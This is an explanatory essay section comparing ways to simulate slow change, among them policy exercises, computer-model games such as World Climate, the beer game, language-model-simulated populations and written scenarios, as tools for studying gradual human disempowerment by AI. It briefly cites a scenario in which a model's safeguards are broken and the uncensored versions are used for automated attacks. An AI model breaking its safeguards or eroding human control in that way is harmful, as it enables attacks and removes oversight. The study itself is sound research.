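Toth describes several ways to vary the workshop. One version opens with a crisis that grew out of decades of decisions, each reasonable at the time. In another, players receive a description of a surprising future and write the history that led to it. When IIASA tried this second version with students, it produced few useful lessons, and Toth concluded that it would probably work better during preparation. For an AI exercise, former officials could receive a description of a country in 2050 whose ministries cannot work without AI, and explain how it got there.

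Toth also proposes a scenario clock that keeps running while the players talk. If five years pass every 30 to 60 minutes, a four-hour session covers 20 to 40 years. Players receive regular reports and can intervene whenever they like. Nobody has to ask them for an action, so doing nothing no longer feels like a wasted turn. Toth thinks this version would suit fairly simple systems best.

### What the forest workshops found hard

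IIASA first tried the method in the summer of 1986, with students playing officials, company managers and environmental campaigners over three ten-year rounds. Toth (1988) reports in *Practicing the Future. Part 2* that the players had no consistent set of indicators and could not tell what their policies had achieved. The rules ignored budgets and political influence. The first scenario, at four pages, told players too little, while the second came with about 30 pages of statistics and overwhelmed them.

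Duinker, Nilsson and Toth (1993), in *Testing the "Policy Exercise" in Studies of Europe's Forest Sector*, describe these trials and four later workshops. For one workshop, they asked a former president of a Swedish forest-products company to run the firm again, a decade at a time. This went much better, but he wanted to see how things were going within each decade. The organisers suggest letting players leave conditional instructions, such as to build a paper plant if energy prices stay below a certain level.

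Players also found it very difficult to treat a future year as the present. They kept thinking about 2000 or 2010 as people in the late 1980s would. More preparation and better writing may help, but longer turns make the problem worse because each one takes players further from the world they know.

Duinker and colleagues also noticed that the company might prosper in the scenario however badly Europe's forests declined, and the exercise would then reveal little about forests. This mismatch would be worth showing in a game about gradual disempowerment because, according to the thesis, firms can do well while people lose influence. The organisers would have to report both outcomes, or a player whose firm was succeeding would have no reason to notice the loss of influence.

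Working out the consequences of each round took a long time. At a workshop in Uppsala, three organisers needed a few hours to write up the first decade, which they had largely planned beforehand, and about twice as long for the second. The students complained that they couldn't see how their policies had led to the results. At the last workshop, eight policy participants needed four or five analysts and six facilitators, who worked late into the night. The organisers stopped after two of the three planned rounds, by which time they had met their objectives and the participants were tiring of the repetition.

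The organisers first thought the content offered "nothing new under the sun". They later decided that such workshops should supply material for analysis instead of finished policy lessons. Support did not arrive in time for them to hold an exercise meant to produce such lessons. Their tests therefore show that people can play through two decades of slow change in a few days, but not that doing so improves anyone's decisions.

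The long preparation would be a bigger problem for an exercise about AI than it was for one about forests. A forest scenario drafted in spring is still usable in winter, but Anthropic reported a steep rise in delegation within six months, so an AI scenario could be out of date before the workshop began.

### Games that run on a computer model

The analysts spent much of their night work calculating how one thing affected another, which a computer can do quickly. In Fish Banks, a game designed by Dennis Meadows, teams run fishing companies that share the same waters. They decide how many ships to own and where to send them, and a computer model calculates the catch and how many fish are left to breed.

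A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the model adds. The sea can hold 1,000 units of fish, and each year the fish that remain after the catch grow by 20 per cent, up to that limit. Every ship catches 10 units as long as there are enough fish. A fleet of 16 ships takes 160 units, the remaining 840 grow back to 1,000, and fishing can continue indefinitely. With 20 ships, the stock falls like this:

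| Start of year | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish in the sea** | 1,000 | 912 | 785 | 603 | 483 | 340 | 168 |
| **Catch that year** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 168 at most |

The catch stays steady for nine years, so a company that looks only at its catch sees no problem. At the beginning, the teams could prevent the decline by giving up four ships in total. By the start of year eight, they would have to cut the fleet from 20 ships to 8 just to stop the stock from falling further. No team plans the collapse, and the facilitator doesn't have to remember it.

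World Climate, described by Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, applies the same approach to international negotiations. Participants form six delegations, including China, India and the European Union, and try to agree on a plan that keeps warming well below 2°C by 2100. Each delegation chooses when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also decides what to do about forests and how much money to give to a climate fund or request from it.

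The facilitator enters the pledges into a climate model called C-ROADS, which calculates the result in about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short, and often leads to about 3.3°C of warming. The delegations then negotiate new pledges for the same period once or twice more. Repeating the century lets them correct their mistakes, which real governments can't do.

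Participants are often surprised that their pledges achieve so little. The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub, which keeps filling as long as water flows in faster than it drains. Suppose people add 40 units of carbon dioxide a year, and plants and oceans remove 20. If people cut their emissions by a quarter, to 30, the amount in the air still rises by 10 units a year. The same arithmetic applies to skills. If a bank loses ten experienced loan officers to retirement each year and trains two replacements, doubling the training to four still leaves it with six fewer each year.

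#### What World Climate changed

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed 2,042 participants in eight countries before and after 39 sessions. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were keener to learn about it and act on it. MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reports that 81 per cent of them became more motivated to combat climate change. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who favoured it.

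People whose sense of urgency grew more also tended to become more willing to act and more eager to learn. Gains in knowledge were not associated with either change. The experience of making a serious offer and seeing it fall short in the model may therefore matter more than the facts people learn from it, although the survey shows only that urgency and motivation rose together.

These results are encouraging for designers of games about slow change. The psychological experiments on hard-to-picture diseases suggested that a gradual danger might seem less likely after people tried to imagine it, but these participants felt afterward that a slow danger was more urgent. However, gradual loss of control to AI lacks two advantages of climate change, which had been in the news for decades and gives players one number to care about, the temperature in 2100.

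The study is also limited as evidence for role-play because participants heard a briefing on climate change during the session and may have responded to that instead of the negotiation. Participants who said they intended to act may also not have done so. The researchers checked whether the results depended on people who chose to attend or answer the surveys. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* reports that the model also improved the knowledge and attitudes of high school and college students, but that research comes from the same university group.

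#### What a model of delegation would need

C-ROADS closely reproduces the climate record since 1850, which gives players a reason to trust it. Nobody has a comparable record of how firms and ministries come to depend on AI, so any equations a designer wrote for that process would be guesses.

Building the model from what the players know can make those guesses useful. *Strategic Microworlds and System Dynamics Modelling* (Morecroft, 1988) describes "microworlds", computer models that let managers play with their own knowledge of a business and debate changes of strategy. Bank managers could estimate how quickly unused skills fade, run the model and argue about the result. Users of C-ROADS can likewise change uncertain assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

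World Climate represents slow change much better than it represents change that depends on many separate actors. When the team playing India promises falling emissions, the model assumes that hundreds of millions of people and firms comply. A similar game about AI could show how long a lost skill takes to recover, but it would still let a minister halt delegation to AI across an economy by announcing it. The designer would need a second model of how firms respond to the minister, which is the part researchers know least about.

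### Players who mishandle delays

A model can delay effects, but players may still act as if they were immediate. The best-known demonstration is the beer game, in which players run the links in a supply chain, such as a shop, a wholesaler and a brewery, and order stock from one another. Orders and deliveries both take time.

Suppose a player runs a wholesaler that is 20 cases short, and deliveries take four weeks. If the player orders 20 extra cases every week until the first ones arrive, they will have ordered 80 to cover a shortage of 20. The player then stops ordering, and the supplier's sales collapse. As each business in the supply chain overreacts to the orders it receives, small changes in what customers buy can become large swings in orders at the brewery, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

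*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), an experiment published in a journal in 1989, attributes such swings to misperceptions of feedback. Players respond to the current shortage and give too little weight to orders already on the way.

They do this even when they have good information. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, removed the usual business reasons for the swings and told every player how likely each level of customer demand was, but the bullwhip effect persisted. Publishing the rules of an AI game may therefore not be enough to prevent this behaviour. A government team might start a programme to retrain officials, see no improvement in the next turn, and then either start two more or conclude that training doesn't work and cancel it.

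Fu and Gonzalez ran two experiments with the beer game and found that players improved significantly when they repeated it, which challenges the view that people cannot learn to manage such systems. Most players of AI games play only once, so organisers mainly see beginners' mistakes. These mistakes may still be informative, because a society that becomes dependent on AI may not get a second attempt. An organiser who wants to teach people to handle delays should run the same short game several times instead of one long one.

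### Populations simulated by language models

Equations represent a population as a few totals. A designer could instead write descriptions of a thousand voters or bank managers and ask a language model how each would respond to the latest events. The simulated people could react to one another between turns, so the human players would face public opinion that nobody at the table controlled, instead of relying on a single player to represent the whole public.

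A simulated population can match real people on average and still produce the wrong outcome. Suppose there are 100 banks. The first delegates its lending to AI whatever the others do, the second delegates once one bank has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have delegated. If the second bank instead waits for two others, only the first bank delegates, even though the average number of others a bank waits for has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example to explain why one crowd riots and an almost identical one does not.

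A test of a simulated public should compare averages, how much people differ, which groups change their minds first and how opinions move after an event. The fairest comparison uses polls taken after the model's training data ends, because that data may include the results of earlier ones. Adding more simulated people doesn't correct an error they all share. If a model overstates everyone's trust in AI by ten points, the average of a million answers will be ten points too high.

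An AI system asked to act as a ministry will normally respond at once, as a human player does. To reproduce a real ministry's delays, the designer would have to add a queue of orders, and much of the delay would then come from that rule rather than from how the language model simulates a ministry.

#### Snow Globe

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, which uses language models to play open-ended war games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system can play allies or opponents, write new events in response to players' actions, judge outcomes and run whole games without people. A designer could therefore run the same scenario hundreds of times, which is impractical with human players.

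In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA held a game in which six people worked out a response to a fictional geopolitical situation. Each had an AI assistant with a chosen temperament, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Strategist. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Presumably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The game studied how people work with AI, not whether simulated characters behave like the people they represent.

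The preparatory tests give some reason for doubt. The small model Mistral 7B often turned to diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character would not have. A larger model did so less. The assistants that the team tailored to individual players were also surprisingly alike. If the characters in a simulated public share such a tendency, the public will look more united than a real one. Newer models may play their parts better, but a designer would still have to test them.

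Brennan and colleagues see the models' tendency to make things up as an advantage, because an adjudicator must invent plausible consequences for unexpected actions. This works well for the next move in a crisis. Over 20 years of scenario time, however, each invented consequence becomes the basis for the next, so the outcome can be unrealistic even if every step is plausible.

Mixed games may be more useful for studying delegation directly. Participants in the April game often used their assistants and were generally receptive to their recommendations. Only one of the six, the most experienced at writing prompts, explicitly asked an assistant to give its sources and show its reasoning. An organiser could save the chat logs from a longer game and measure whether players check fewer answers, or accept more recommendations unchanged, as the game goes on. Any reliance would then come from the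 players' own behaviour instead of an adjudicator's announcement. A day of play could show how quickly people stop checking, though it can't reproduce the loss of a profession's skills.

### Written scenarios

A written scenario needs no turns or players, so its writer can cover gradual change in a few paragraphs or spend as long as necessary on a year in which very little happens. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five futures with two endings each. They vary mainly in whether AI research accelerates or levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. One future, "Big AI", closely resembles a gradual loss of control. AI assistants become indispensable for planning, writing and company, public scepticism fades, and a few firms end up controlling the tools of daily life.

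Even so, the scenario uses crises to move the story along. A wave of deepfakes pushes the United States towards restricting freely available models, and one of the two endings concerns a handful of firms that even governments cannot challenge. In another of the futures, a research collective breaks a model's safeguards by December 2027, and hackers use the resulting uncensored versions to launch a wave of automated attacks. These writers did not have to fill turns or entertain players, so the game format cannot be the only reason writers turn to dramatic events.

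One advantage of written scenarios is that readers can check their assumptions. The "Plateau" scenario, for example, has AI progress levelling off by late 2026. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up makes that look wrong, and a reader can revise the scenario to match. A game's assumptions are often harder to find, particularly if only the facilitator knows them.

The main weakness of written accounts is that nobody in the story can disagree with its author. If the plot requires voters to accept their growing dependence on AI, they accept it. In a game, someone playing a union leader might call a strike in the second turn, and the organiser would have to work out what happens next. Reviewers can object to a draft, but they aren't trying to win and rarely work as hard as players to avoid the outcome. Written accounts may therefore make gradual loss of control look more inevitable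 than it is, while games tend to leave it out.

The two can be combined if a writer prepares the slow background, lets players try to change it at several points and rewrites the rest after each attempt. IIASA did something similar with its future histories, and a language model could now draft the updates that the analysts stayed up at night to write. The experts would still need to check the drafts, since it is easier to write a fluent account of a decade than a correct one.

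### How the methods compare

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because organisers seldom publish their budgets.

| Method | Time span covered | Who supplies the slow dynamics | What can surprise the designer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-session AI game** | A few years to about 15 | The facilitator, or a few written rules | Players' actions and bargains | Low: an afternoon and one or more facilitators |
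| **Policy exercise** | Two or three decades in IIASA's tests, up to a century in principle | A control team of experts | Players' policies, and disagreements between them and the experts | High: months of preparation, several days of senior people's time, and as many staff as players |
| **Game with a computer model** | Decades, or to 2100 in World Climate | Equations | Players' bargains, and the combined effect of their decisions | High to build and test the model, low to run each session |
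| **Population simulated by a language model** | Any, though errors build up | The language model and the designer's descriptions | Chains of reactions, which may be hard to tell from the model's errors | Low per run, high to check against real people |
| **Mixed human and AI play** | As the scenario requires, but players' own reliance on AI can be observed only during the session | The players' habits, plus whatever the AI system invents | How readily people accept the AI's suggestions | Moderate: software, a session and analysis of the logs |
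| **Written scenario** | Any | The writer | Reviewers' objections, and later events | Low to moderate: weeks or months of writing and review |
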